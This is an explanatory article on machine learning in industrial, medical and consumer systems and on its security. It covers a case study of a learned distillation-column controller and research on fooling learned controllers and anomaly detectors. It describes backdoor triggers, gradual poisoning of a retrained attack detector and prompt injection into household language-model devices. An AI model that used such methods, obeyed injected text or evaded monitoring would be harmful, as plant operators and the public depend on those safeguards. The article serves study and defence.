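# Machine learning in critical infrastructure and consumer devices: uses and security risks

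## What is an embedded machine-learning system, and where can it be attacked?

Machine learning is a way of making software that derives its behaviour from data instead of from rules written by a programmer. The result is a model, a function that takes in numbers, such as the pixel values of a picture or the temperatures in a tank, and outputs a prediction or a decision. An embedded machine-learning system is a machine or device in which a model helps to sense, decide or act. Examples include a driver-assistance camera and a controller that adjusts the valves of a refinery.

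Errors in these systems have physical consequences, which is the main difference from a translation program or a film recommender. The US National Academies' consensus study *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) lists machinery whose failure can injure people or damage property and the environment, including flight controls, water treatment, ventilators, chemical plants, train brakes and missile guidance. Most of these kinds of machinery existed before modern machine learning. Cars already depend on learned models, but the use of machine learning in many of the other fields is still exploratory.

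| Sector | What the model decides | What an error can do |
|---|---|---|
| Process industry | How far to open a valve; whether readings look abnormal | Overpressure, fire, toxic release |
| Medicine | Where an organ or incision line lies; whether a scan shows a tumour | A cut in the wrong place, a missed cancer |
| Weapons | Which object is the target; how to steer towards it | Deaths of civilians or friendly troops |
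| Cars | Whether the thing ahead is a person; when to brake | A collision |
| Homes | What a spoken command meant; what a robot may grip or push | A burn, a fall, a door open to an intruder |

### From the sensor to the actuator

Take a car approaching a person on a dark road. Light reaches the camera, whose chip turns it into a grid of numbers. The car's computer feeds the grid to the model, which combines those numbers with its weights (the numbers that training has set) and puts out scores: so much for "pedestrian", so much for "bicycle". Engineers call this step inference, and it can run in the vehicle or on a remote server. Control logic then weighs the scores against thresholds and other sensors and sends a command to an actuator, in this case the brakes. In a chemical plant the sensor might be a thermometer, and a programmable logic controller (PLC), the rugged computer that reads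 sensors and drives valves and motors, would pass on the command. The chain is much the same everywhere:

physical world → sensor → model → control logic → actuator → physical world

Three more paths lead into the system from outside. One is training data, which enters before the machine runs and which developers often get from third parties. interface's *Securing Artificial Intelligence*, an early policy paper by Sven Herpig, points out that conventional software has no such entry point, and that much of this one may be outside the control of the company or agency running the system.

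The next path for an attack is the network, which connects sensors, models and controllers to each other and often to the vendor's servers. In a factory, it is part of the operational technology (OT), the computers and networks that monitor and control physical processes. Engineers sort OT into layers called the Purdue levels. In a house, the network connects the Internet of Things (IoT), ordinary objects with sensors, computing and a connection.

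Over-the-air updates are another path for attack. They deliver new firmware (the permanent software that runs the hardware) or new weights. New weights come from new training, so updates also reopen training to attack, and the new training data may come from the machines themselves.

### How a learned component differs from ordinary code

An engineer can look up what a hand-written controller does at a pressure of 12 bar by finding the line of code that handles it. A neural network has no such line, because its behaviour depends on all its weights together. During training, an algorithm adjusts these millions or billions of weights to reduce the loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's outputs are on the training examples. Nobody can yet interpret the weights well enough to find the model's errors by inspecting them.

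A machine-learning model has no written specification to check it against. According to the National Academies, the training examples serve as the specification. They are always incomplete because nobody can collect every possible input. One system for telling bears from dogs turned out to treat snow in the background as evidence of a bear. A code reviewer would have quickly rejected such a rule, but the system had learned it from examples, so it did not appear in any code to review.

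Code analysis and requirements tracing, two of the usual checks on safety software, may not suffice for learned components, according to the National Academies. Formal proofs of correct behaviour cover only narrow classes of disturbance and do not scale to large networks. Developers are then left with testing, which finds only the faults that the chosen tests trigger.

A programmer can correct a fault in conventional software by editing the faulty line, but developers of a model usually have to collect examples of the failing case, retrain, and test again, since retraining can disrupt behaviour that used to be right. Sometimes they can instead put a fixed rule around the model and leave the weights alone. Models also need retraining because of drift, the loss of accuracy that occurs when real conditions no longer match the training data. The National Academies describe a racing drone with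 a learned controller that beat the Swiss champion by half a second, but human champions easily outflew it after a small change to the track.

Such components appear to fall far short of what safety engineers expect. The committee compares 97.0 percent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition, with an allowed error rate of one in a billion for safety-critical systems. Taken at face value, the error rate on ImageNet is 30 million times the allowed rate. The comparison is loose, since one figure is for mislabelled photographs and the other is for failures in a whole engineered system, and the committee's evidence stops at the end of 2024. But a few more points of accuracy would do little to narrow a gap that large, and the committee concludes that machine-learning methods alone cannot close it.

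### Safety and security

Safety is freedom from physical harm to people and property, while security is the protection of data and systems against deliberate interference. In 2018 an autonomous Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian who was walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Its perception system had repeatedly changed its classification of the pedestrian between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object, which delayed the braking. This was a safety failure that involved no attacker. In the same year researchers staged a security failure by putting stickers on stop signs, which caused a model to classify them as speed-limit signs.

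Security breaches and safety failures can occur without each other. A thief who copies a model's weights breaches security but may hurt nobody. The two risks also have to be estimated differently. Safety engineers combine how often a harm occurs with how severe it is, and they can estimate the frequency of accidental faults from tests and field records. An attacker looks for the one input in a million that makes the model fail and then presents it every time, so a low error rate on ordinary inputs offers little reassurance about security.

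### Five attacks and where each enters

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, sorts attacks by the stage at which they happen and the access the attacker needs.

An evasion attack alters the input to a trained model to cause a mistake, without changing the model's weights. The attacker can put something in the scene that the sensor picks up or, if they can alter data on the network, change the readings just after they leave the sensor. Full knowledge of the model helps, but an attacker who sees only its outputs can often succeed with fewer than 1,000 queries, or can develop the attack on a substitute model and then use it on the target.

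A poisoning attack corrupts the data or updates from which a model learns, so it enters through the training path or the update path. For example, operators often retrain industrial attack detectors on data from the running plant to keep up with drift. Vassilev and colleagues describe research in which an attacker imitates the signals of corrupted sensors during that retraining, and the detector then lets the real attack pass.

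A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a model shows only when a trigger chosen by the attacker appears. The attacker plants it during training, for instance by adding a small patch to some training pictures and changing their labels, and later sets it off by showing the patch to the sensor. Researchers have used sunglasses and earrings as triggers against face recognition. Testing can miss a backdoor because the model can perform normally on every test that lacks the trigger.

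In model extraction, an attacker copies a model's weights or imitates its behaviour without permission, by sending it many queries over the network or by gaining access to the device that stores it. For a machine that moves, the theft matters mostly because a good copy lets the attacker practise an evasion attack in private.

Prompt injection is an attack on devices that contain a language model, a model that takes in and produces text. The attacker places text or speech in the input, and the model wrongly treats it as an instruction. This design weakness arises because developers combine their own trusted instructions with untrusted outside material, and the model receives both as one stream. In a household device, the injected words could arrive through the microphone, through a camera that reads a label, or over the network in a message that the assistant summarises.

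An attacker who can reach the control logic directly does not need to attack the model. A forged command to a PLC opens the valve regardless of the model's output, and the taxonomy leaves such attacks to conventional cybersecurity. According to the taxonomy, researchers have demonstrated many evasion attacks only in research settings. The prominent real-world cases it describes involve face recognition for identity checks, phishing pages and malware, not models that control physical machinery.

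### Why tiny changes add up

Evasion has a compact mathematical form. Write x for the input, y for the correct answer, f for the model with weights w, and L for the loss. The attacker looks for a change δ that solves

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; L\big(f_w(x+\delta),\, y\big)$$

The condition under "max" means that no single input may change by more than ε, which keeps the alteration too small to matter to a person. Within that limit, the attacker looks for the change that makes the model's error as large as possible. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) treats this as the inner half of a larger problem. In the outer half, the defender chooses the weights that keep that worst-case error as small as possible. *Robustifying Binary Classification to Adversarial Perturbation* (2020) formulates the same two problems for a classifier simple enough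 to solve by hand.

Such a classifier multiplies each input by its weight and adds up the products. Suppose a positive total means "obstacle" and an obstacle is really there. The loss grows as the total falls, so the attacker wants to lower the total as far as the limit allows. The best way is to decrease every input with a positive weight by the full ε and increase every input with a negative weight by the same amount, since each of these changes lowers the total.

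Suppose the model has 1,000 inputs, each weight is 0.1 in size, and ε is 0.01. Shifting one input moves the score by only 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, but shifting all 1,000 together can move it by 1,000 × 0.001 = 1.0. That can lower a score of +0.6 to −0.4, so the model no longer detects the obstacle. Lecture notes from MIT give the general rule that the score moves by ε times the sum of the sizes of the weights.

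The shifts have a large effect mainly because they all push the score in the same direction. If the same thousand shifts had random signs, as sensor noise roughly does, most would cancel and the score would typically move by about 0.03. A model can therefore cope with ordinary noise for years and still fail against a deliberate change no larger than that noise. The possible effect also grows with the number of inputs. With weights of the same size, shifting 20 inputs would move the score by at most 0.02, but a camera supplies hundreds of thousands of pixel values. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), which put forward this explanation, calls the effect a kind of "accidental steganography", in which the model responds to a faint signal that lines up with its weights even when other signals are much stronger.

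It is less clear whether this explanation holds for deep networks. Many of them are piecewise linear, meaning that they behave like the simple classifier within small regions of the input space and change their effective weights at the borders. The 2014 explanation assumes that the original input and its altered version lie in the same region. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this assumption and found that they lie in different regions, with more borders along the attack's direction than along a random one. The assumption therefore fails, although attacks based on it work well. The sum above explains fairly well why high-dimensional inputs are vulnerable, but it is only part of the reason deep networks err. Defenses are also incomplete. The National Academies report that accuracy under attack is not much more than 70 percent on RobustBench, a public test of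 resistance to these attacks.

### Early and recent statements of the concern

Bruce Schneier, a writer on computer security, warns about two trends in a passage from his 2018 book *Click Here to Kill Everybody*, which Literary Hub published separately as *Autonomous Everything*. People let algorithms act without supervision, and they give them "physical agency", the ability to affect the world directly, in medical devices, cars and power plants. Attackers can hack the software and falsify the inputs it relies on. The algorithms also run fast and in many copies, so the damage can be done before a person steps in. Schneier thinks a human supervisor is a safeguard only if that person really makes the decision. An officer who never contradicts the targeting software has in effect handed the decision over to it.

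Schneier's examples of runaway speed came from finance, including the 2010 "flash crash." For machines that move, he cited weaknesses researchers had found in surgical and industrial robots, but no case of an attacker using one to injure someone. He was also less alarmed about artificial intelligence itself than the book's title suggests. He wrote that most of the risk of driverless cars already existed in connected cars with drivers. This point is useful because it places much of the danger in the network and software around the model, where a better model would do little to help.

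Seven years later, a National Academies committee studied the problem in terms of safety. It considered only physical harm, leaving out privacy, fairness and chatbots. Its central finding is that the people who build models and the people who certify dangerous machinery have different methods, standards and cultures, and rarely talk to each other. The committee says less about security, but it does say that joining models to physical systems amplifies their security weaknesses, and it names vehicles, drones and energy grids as possible targets. It also states that it does not advocate broad public trust in safety-critical systems with learned components.

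The New Lines Institute (2026), a think tank, cites the committee but draws a stronger conclusion, that state-of-the-art machine learning has not met the standard for use in safety-critical systems. The committee's numbers are consistent with that conclusion for models working without human supervision, but the committee does not rule out such uses. It wants engineers to assume that the model will sometimes be wrong and to design the rest of the system to compensate. For example, a vehicle could rely on radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) when the camera fails, or slow down when the model signals that it is uncertain.

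## How does machine learning control industrial processes?

The harm that a model can do in a plant depends largely on where it runs and on whether its output goes to a person or straight to a valve. The Purdue levels give the location, from the sensors on the pipes up to the office computers. In December 2025 CISA and ASD’s ACSC, the national cybersecurity agencies of the United States and Australia, joined seven other agencies in publishing guidance on AI in OT. Their examples for each level are roughly these:

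| Purdue level | Equipment | What models do there |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors, valves, motors | Learn from the readings that these devices produce |
| 1: local controllers | PLCs and similar computers | Spot abnormal readings, balance loads, hold a known safe state |
| 2: local supervision | Operator screens and the distributed control system (DCS), which runs a whole process | Find early signs of equipment trouble and alert operators |
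| 3: site-wide supervision | Production-management software; historians, the databases of past readings | Predict maintenance needs, recommend operating changes |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Office computers | Analyse exported plant data, improve workflows |

Predictive models, which forecast a value or sort readings into classes, mostly run at levels 0 to 3. Large language models mostly run at levels 4 and 5. The agencies prefer that a plant push data out to such models instead of giving them a standing connection into the OT network, because an attacker could also use that connection.

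Some machine learning models only monitor equipment. One might read data from a generator and warn of a failure 30 days ahead, and its mistakes lead to missed or unnecessary repairs. Other models suggest a setting, and an operator decides whether to enter it. A model that controls a process sends its output directly to a valve or changes the target that a conventional controller then follows. CISA and ASD's ACSC urge caution about direct control because a problem can escalate before operators notice it, and they recommend limiting such control where no human is in the loop. Nearly all the uses they list are for monitoring or advice.

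### Feedback control and what learning adds

A feedback controller measures a quantity, compares it with a target, acts to shrink the difference, and repeats. The standard method in the process industries is PID control, short for proportional-integral-derivative, which Nicolas Minorsky proposed in 1922. If e is the target minus the measurement and u is the command to the valve, then

$$u(t) = K_p\,e(t) + K_i\int_0^t e(\tau)\,d\tau + K_d\,\frac{de(t)}{dt}$$

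Suppose a tank should be 50 percent full and the sensor reads 46, so e is 4. With K_p set to 2, the first term opens the inlet valve by 8 percentage points. The second term adds up past errors, so it keeps opening the valve while the tank stays low. The third responds to how fast the error is changing and eases the valve back before the level overshoots. An engineer needs only the three K values and the recent readings to predict what the controller will do.

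PID control copes badly with several disturbances at once and with targets that change often, according to Yokogawa (2022), a Japanese maker of control systems. Many plants therefore add advanced process control (APC), which uses a mathematical model to predict how the process will respond and adjusts the targets of the PID loops. APC has trouble with rapid vaporisation, large changes in the raw material and changes in machinery. Yokogawa has an interest in stressing these weaknesses because it sells an alternative based on machine learning, but they are why people still turn some valves by hand.

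In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The engineer writes the reward, a score for each step, and the training algorithm looks for a policy, a rule that turns the current readings into an action. The usual objective is

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\, r_t\Big]$$

where π is the policy, r is the reward at step t, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Lademann, Vincent and colleagues (2026), in *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems*, describe such a controller for the heating network of a research factory in Darmstadt. The network has two units that burn gas to make both heat and electricity, a boiler, and a heat store. The reward subtracts the cost of electricity, gas and maintenance, and adds penalties for water that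 is too cool and for switching machines on too often.

The choice of γ matters because the controller acts every 180 seconds, or 480 times a day, while electricity prices follow a daily cycle. With γ at 0.99, a saving one day ahead counts for less than 1 percent of the same saving now, so the controller would gain little by storing heat for tomorrow. With γ at 0.999, the later saving counts for about 62 percent.

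A PID loop corrects the present error and cannot plan ahead. APC can, but it needs accurate equations that a computer can solve while the plant runs. Reinforcement learning moves most of the computing into training and usually produces a neural network that turns readings into actions almost instantly. However, engineers cannot work out the network's behaviour from three settings, as they can with a PID loop.

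Trial and error on a live chemical plant would be dangerous, so training generally takes place in a simulator. According to *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025), this is difficult because quality and safety limits must hold strictly, plants can rarely supply enough experimental data, and detailed simulators are often too slow to generate the rest. Many plants therefore run on manually written recipes, with simple linear controllers underneath. The paper proposes keeping the recipe and using reinforcement learning to tune its parameters. Bloor, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Control-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Chemical Processes*, instead built a PID layer into the neural network. On a simulated stirred-tank reactor, the combination outperformed both a fixed PID controller and ordinary deep reinforcement learning.

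### The butadiene column at ENEOS Materials

The best-documented learned controller in a chemical plant operates a distillation column in Yokkaichi, Japan. The column purifies butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber, by separating it from a substance with a similar boiling point. The plant belonged to JSR Corporation until April 2022, when JSR sold the business that became ENEOS Materials.

Most of the plant already ran automatically, but operators still adjusted two valves on this column about every 15 minutes, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*. They had to keep the liquid in the column at a steady level while using as much waste heat as possible, and sudden rain or snow could upset the balance. ENEOS chose the column because it still needed manual control, and the company did not want to replace PID or APC loops that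 worked.

The project began in August 2020. Engineers built a simulator of the plant and trained the model on it with an algorithm that Yokogawa and the Nara Institute of Science and Technology had developed in 2018. They then checked the model against past operating data, including how it would have acted when problems occurred, and against live data. Yokogawa also asked whether veteran operators were satisfied with its instructions. If the engineers could not explain the model's behaviour, or saw no clear energy benefit, they trained it again.

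For the next six months, operators read the model's recommendations and typed the ones they accepted into the DCS. The model then controlled the column's valves directly for 35 days, from January 17 to February 21, 2022. Control Global reports that operators never took over manually in that time and that no product fell outside specification.

The test resumed after a maintenance shutdown and lasted about a year in total. Yokogawa and ENEOS Materials then announced the system's formal adoption (Yokogawa, 2023). They reported that it ran stably while outdoor temperatures varied by about 40°C over the seasons, and they kept the same model after modifying the plant during the shutdown. Steam use and the related carbon dioxide emissions were 40 percent lower than under manual control. By 2026 the model had been in routine use for more than four years.

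ENEOS Materials kept several barriers around it:

- Fixed rules limit what the model may do.
- The alarms of the existing DCS stay active.
- Interlocks, fixed mechanisms that block a dangerous action whatever the controller commands, remain in place.
- Operators can stop the model and return to conventional control.

Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at the company, summed up the principle as "the AI model was never the only safety barrier".

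All these figures come from the vendor and its customer, and Yokogawa sponsored the coverage that included the Control Global article. The 40 percent figure refers to the steam that the plant had used to maintain the liquid level, not the plant's total consumption, and the comparison is with people adjusting valves by hand. A newer conventional controller might also have saved some of that steam. Four years of routine use is probably better evidence than the steam figure, since a manufacturer has good reason to switch off a controller that spoils its product. But that evidence covers only two valves on one column, with other safeguards around them.

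### Other plants and a less favourable test

Yokogawa (2025) has since reported a larger installation at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Several learned controllers together run the removal of acid gases from natural gas, in which an amine solution absorbs the gases and steam then drives them out of the solution. In early results, the plant used 10 to 15 percent less amine and steam and about 5 percent less electricity. The evaluation was still under way, and these figures also come from the vendor.

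At its Kawasaki refinery, ENEOS Corporation uses a different system, which it developed with the software company Preferred Networks. The system has run a butadiene extraction unit since January 2023, according to Preferred Networks' *ENEOS and PFN Begin Continuous Operation of AI-Based Autonomous Petrochemical Plant System* (2023). Since January 2024 it has also run a crude-oil distillation unit. ENEOS (2024) reports that this unit has 930 sensors and 24 key quantities to control, and that the system adjusts 13 valves at the same time. Controlling it is a much bigger task than controlling the Yokkaichi column. The companies claim better stability and efficiency than manual operation, but they do not describe the system as reinforcement learning.

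Cooling is the other main field of use, and its most famous example is disputed. In 2016, Google's data centres reportedly cut their cooling energy by 40 percent with help from neural network recommendations. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes that critics faulted the claim because it was not peer reviewed or reproducible. According to *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024), a Google system reads thousands of sensors every five minutes, predicts the effect of possible actions and selects the best. The review calls this reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count it as such without a public primary source, because a system can predict outcomes and pick the best option without having learned its policy by trial and error.

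The survey includes live experiments in two commercial buildings, where a learned controller set twelve values and switched equipment on and off. The 2024 review gives savings of about 9 and 13 percent for trials at two facilities, which appear to be the same buildings. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* cites savings of 14 to 21 percent in a production data centre from a controller that learned from recorded data. Savings of this size are plausible, but most work in the field never measures the energy saved in practice. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) criticizes researchers for rarely connecting the accuracy of a forecast with the energy it saves.

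In the Darmstadt heating network described by Lademann and colleagues, the learned controller sent commands through a PLC, where they overrode the existing rule-based control. If the water in the buffer tank left its permitted range, 45 to 85°C during production, the rules took over until the temperature recovered. The designers also limited the controller's choices. Each of the four machines had three possible settings, which makes 81 combinations, and the controller could not stop a heat-and-power unit that had run for less than three hours.

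The controller ran stably on the real network but performed significantly worse than in simulation. Over two days, the simulator's totals were within 6 percent of the measured electricity and 5 percent of the measured gas. But several of its parameters had drifted to the edge of their allowed ranges during calibration, which suggests that the model or the measurements were inaccurate. The heat stores also had only three temperature sensors each, too few to tell how much heat they held. Lademann and colleagues expect that a change of equipment or prices may require a new simulator and new training. That fits poorly with the Yokkaichi model, which returned to operation smoothly after plant modifications. Perhaps those modifications did not affect the column much, but this cannot be determined from the published accounts.

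### What false readings do to a controller

Any feedback control depends on accurate measurements. If an attacker makes the sensor in the tank example report 40 percent when the true level is 50, an ordinary PID controller will keep filling the tank. *Adversarial Regression for Detecting Attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2018) simulated such an attack on the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard test plant in control research. False sensor values drove the reactor's pressure above its safety limit of 3,000 kilopascals about two hours after the attack began. A real reactor could explode at that pressure. The paper is about fooling the plant's learned alarms, so the danger exists even without a learned controller.

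Using a learned controller adds a weakness that image classifiers also have. Small, coordinated changes to the inputs can mislead the controller, so an attacker may not need a plainly wrong reading. *Understanding the Safety Requirements for Learning-based Power Systems Operations* (2021) described how small measurement errors could lead a learned grid controller to make bad decisions even when the attacker has no access to its internals. *Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training* (2021) tested winning programs from a grid-control competition and found them vulnerable in simulation.

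The most detailed recent experiments are on robots. Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*, attacked controllers whose training already included safety. In safe reinforcement learning the policy must earn as much reward as possible while a second score, the safety cost, stays below a limit:

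$$\max_\pi J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi)\le d$$

The attacker in these experiments has no access to the controller's weights and cannot send it test queries. They have 20 recordings of safe operation and can practise in an environment that matches the task. They use these to build a model that imitates the controller, another that predicts the next readings, and a score for how far a situation departs from the safe recordings. During the attack, they take the current readings and use these tools to search for a small change that should lead to danger. They then pass the altered readings to the real controller, which requires control of the data path between sensor and controller.

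The attack was tested on five simulated driving and flying tasks. In one, a car had to stay in a corridor and under a speed limit for 300 steps. It broke these rules in an average of 0.1 steps without an attack and about 257 under the strongest attack. The attack beat random noise of the same size in 12 of 15 combinations of task and strength. Recordings from another controller for the same task worked about as well as recordings from the controller under attack.

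In a driving simulation, the number of steps spent speeding rose from almost zero to about 12 per run, while the reward fell only from 256.5 to 246.7. Anyone who judged the controller by its reward would probably have missed the speeding. Plant managers who judge a controller by its steam savings could likewise miss the process moving closer to a limit.

The researchers also attacked a small wheeled robot on an indoor track. Under attack, it left the track in 17 of 19 runs, typically after about 93 steps. It stayed on the track in all 20 runs without an attack and all 5 with random noise. The researchers altered the processed camera data inside the computer and did not try to fool the camera itself.

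Defences gave mixed results. Fan and colleagues tested adversarial training, in which a controller trains against other attacks. This lowered the safety cost on one car task from 97 to between 65 and 72, but raised it on a drone task from 66 to as much as 259. The 2021 grid study had found that adversarial training helped, so the benefit may depend on how closely the training attacks resemble the real one. Penalising the controller for changing its actions sharply after a small change in its inputs worked better. The best version of this method cut the safety cost on the car task from 97 to 0.8. On the drone task it also protected the controller, but the reward fell from 1,137 to 553. Adding noise to the recordings before release protected some tasks but made the attack more damaging on others.

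Cars that drove more slowly had no violations under weak and medium attacks, and far fewer than the other cars under the strongest attacks. A plant operator could do the equivalent by running further from the pressure or temperature limit, but would lose some of the efficiency the learned controller was supposed to deliver.

### How far the robot results carry over

None of these experiments attacked a chemical process, and Fan and colleagues did not test whether the attack still works when the system's physical behaviour changes. *PC-Gym* (2024), a set of simulated test problems for process control, notes that chemical processes have dynamics and constraints unlike those of the usual reinforcement-learning tasks. The robot figures therefore cannot be used to estimate how often an attack on a column would succeed.

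Some of what the attacker needs would be easy to find in a plant. Data historians store years of readings and control actions from normal operation, the kind of recording the attack uses. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that collecting such data in one place can help an attacker target a physical effect more precisely. A practice environment that matches the plant would be harder to get. The Darmstadt engineers struggled to build an accurate simulator of their own heating network, and manufacturers often do not disclose how their local controllers work. An outsider would have less information, though a rough simulator might be enough.

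Liquid levels and temperatures usually change over minutes or hours, so operators have time to step in if they have a trustworthy reading. Fixed limits on the model's commands also restrict what a controller can do when it receives false readings. The robot study did not test controllers behind a plant's alarms and interlocks. All these safeguards help much less if they rely on the same falsified sensor.

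An attacker who can rewrite sensor data is already inside the OT network and may be able to command the valves directly. False readings would then mainly help hide the attack, because the controller's actions would look reasonable given the values on the operator's screen. One countermeasure is to check each reading before the controller uses it. *Learning-based Framework for Sensor Fault-Tolerant Building HVAC Control with Model-assisted Learning* (2021) does this for temperature readings in a building with a learned climate controller. However, that check was designed for broken sensors, and an attacker could adapt false readings to pass it.

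## Can the learned alarms that guard industrial plants be fooled?

A plant can also use a learned model, called an anomaly detector, to watch for false readings and other signs of an attack. The detector models normal behaviour and raises an alarm when readings depart from it. It usually runs beside the operators' screens and the historian and receives the same sensor values. Engineers mostly train these detectors on normal data alone, because plants have years of normal records and very few of attacks, and staging attacks to collect more could damage the equipment.

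### From readings to an alarm

Many detectors are autoencoders, neural networks that compress a set of readings into fewer numbers and then rebuild the readings from them. The compression forces the network to rely on regularities, such as a tank filling when its inlet is open and its pump is off. It therefore rebuilds familiar combinations well and unfamiliar ones badly. Erba, Taormina and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems*, give the usual score, the average squared error:

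$$\varepsilon = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(r_i - v_i)^2$$

Here n is the number of sensors, r is a reading and v is the rebuilt value. Suppose three sensors, scaled from 0 to 1, read 0.80, 0.20 and 0.60, and the network rebuilds them as 0.78, 0.21 and 0.40. The errors are 0.02, −0.01 and 0.20, so the score is 0.0135, nearly all of it from the third sensor. If the threshold is 0.005, the detector raises an alarm because the score is higher. The detector that Erba and colleagues studied used the 99.5th percentile of the errors on the training data as its threshold. It also averaged the score over several time steps so that one brief spike would not set it off.

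Two measures of performance recur in this research. Suppose an attack produces 100 abnormal readings. The detector flags 80 of them (hits), overlooks 20 (misses) and also flags 10 normal readings (false alarms). The false-negative rate is the share of attack readings it misses, here 20/100 = 0.20. Its complement, 0.80, is the recall. The F1-score counts both kinds of error:

$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{hits}}{2\times\text{hits}+\text{false alarms}+\text{misses}}=\frac{160}{190}\approx 0.84$$

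A lower threshold catches more attacks but adds false alarms, which soon become a burden. On a water-distribution testbed, Erba and colleagues' detector had a recall of 0.68 (a perfect detector scores 1) and wrongly flagged about 1 percent of normal readings. At one reading per second, that comes to more than 14 minutes of false alarms a day.

### Attack records in the training data

A detector trained on normal data depends on that data really being normal. Attack records can get into the training data if someone tampers with the historian, or if an engineer mislabels a period or merges the wrong files. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues, 2026) measured the damage such records do, using data from SWaT (Secure Water Treatment), a small working plant at the Singapore University of Technology and Design. SWaT purifies water in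 six stages, each with its own PLC. The original recordings contain 51 sensor and actuator values per second, over seven days of normal operation and four days with 36 attacks.

The researchers contaminated the training data of 11 detectors in three ways:

- Random injection adds randomly chosen attack records to the normal ones.
- Similarity-targeted injection adds the attack records closest to the plant's average normal state.
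- Feature noise slightly alters some of the normal records. The typical change was 15 percent of each sensor's standard deviation.

The researchers added or altered a number of records equal to 1, 3, 5 or 10 percent of the normal training set. They repeated each combination with three random seeds, for 396 contaminated runs, and tested every detector on untouched data. The last column below gives each detector's largest loss of F1 in any condition.

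| Detector | Basis of its score | Clean F1 | Clean false-negative rate | Largest loss of F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM autoencoder | Error in rebuilding 30 consecutive readings | 0.881 | 0.203 | 0.442 |
| Local outlier factor | Density around a reading compared with its 20 neighbours | 0.876 | 0.137 | 0.660 |
| Angle-based detection | Angles to 10 neighbours | 0.874 | 0.201 | 0.674 |
| Autoencoder | Error in rebuilding one reading | 0.867 | 0.203 | 0.302 |
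| Nearest neighbours | Distance to the fifth-nearest training record | 0.848 | 0.226 | 0.648 |
| One-class SVM | Position relative to a learned boundary | 0.814 | 0.292 | 0.068 |
| PCA | Departure from the main patterns of variation | 0.813 | 0.308 | 0.045 |
| Histograms | Rarity of each sensor's value | 0.771 | 0.343 | 0.007 |
| Cluster-based outlier factor | Distance from large clusters | 0.754 | 0.387 | 0.182 |
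| Isolation forest | Number of random splits needed to isolate a reading | 0.733 | 0.416 | 0.000 |
| Minimum covariance determinant | Distance from a trimmed average | 0.726 | 0.321 | 0.126 |

Random injection did the most harm. At 1 percent, it cut the F1 score of the LSTM autoencoder, which follows sequences of readings over time, from 0.881 to 0.440. Nearest-neighbour detection fell from 0.848 to 0.335, the local outlier factor from 0.876 to 0.398 and angle-based detection from 0.874 to 0.305. These were four of the five best detectors on clean data. The ordinary autoencoder declined more gradually, to about 0.566 at 10 percent.

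In their worst conditions, the three methods based on neighbours scored 0.20 to 0.22. About 12 percent of the readings in the test data came from attacks, so an alarm that flagged every reading as an attack would also have scored about 0.22.

Similarity-targeted injection often did less harm at small budgets, but the neighbour methods failed badly at larger ones. Feature noise had little effect, which is unsurprising given how small it was.

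### Why neighbour methods break

Nearest-neighbour detection treats a reading as normal if five training records lie close to it. The researchers trained this detector on a sample of 50,000 records. If 1 percent came from attacks, the sample contained about 500 attack records, an average of 14 for each of the 36 attacks. Successive readings during an attack resemble each other, so a new attack reading can easily lie close to five of them. The detector then treats it as normal, regardless of the other 49,500 records.

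PCA (principal component analysis) instead finds the few patterns that account for most of the variation in the whole training set (here, 90 percent). A few attack records among hundreds of thousands of normal ones barely shift those patterns. Histograms also pool all the records, and an isolation forest averages the results of 100 random trees. Each tree was trained on only 256 records, two or three of them from attacks when attacks made up 1 percent of the training data.

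However, the stable detectors were weaker to begin with. Contaminated training data did not measurably worsen the isolation forest's performance, but it missed 42 percent of attack readings even after clean training. PCA and the one-class SVM seem the better compromise. PCA's F1 score is about 0.07 lower than the LSTM autoencoder's on clean data but stays above 0.76 in every contaminated condition. PCA also trained in 1.5 seconds, compared with 140 for the autoencoder.

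Ozbek and colleagues used one dataset and tuned some detectors much more than others. They set every alarm threshold with clean, labelled validation data that included attacks. Few plants have such data, and a corrupted archive would probably corrupt the threshold too. For most detectors, they split the readings at random, so a planted record and a test record could come from the same attack, seconds apart. The random split may exaggerate the harm to neighbour methods, at least for attacks unlike the planted ones.

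None of the contamination was optimised against a particular detector, so PCA's stability here does not show that it would withstand a capable attacker. Ozbek and colleagues cite earlier research outside industrial control in which deliberate poisoning distorted PCA detectors in particular.

### Gradual poisoning of a detector that keeps learning

*Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai, 2020) studies an attacker who controls only one sensor and uses it to poison a detector that is regularly retrained on live plant data. The attacker might, for example, want to overflow a tank by reporting a falsely low level. Reporting the false level all at once would trigger the alarm, but small false changes might not. When the detector retrains on those changes, it learns to treat them as normal, so the attacker can then make slightly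 larger ones without triggering the alarm.

The attacker's problem has two nested parts, like the evasion and training problem described earlier:

$$\min_{P}\; L(A, w^*) \quad \text{where} \quad w^* = \arg\min_{w} L(T \cup P,\, w)$$

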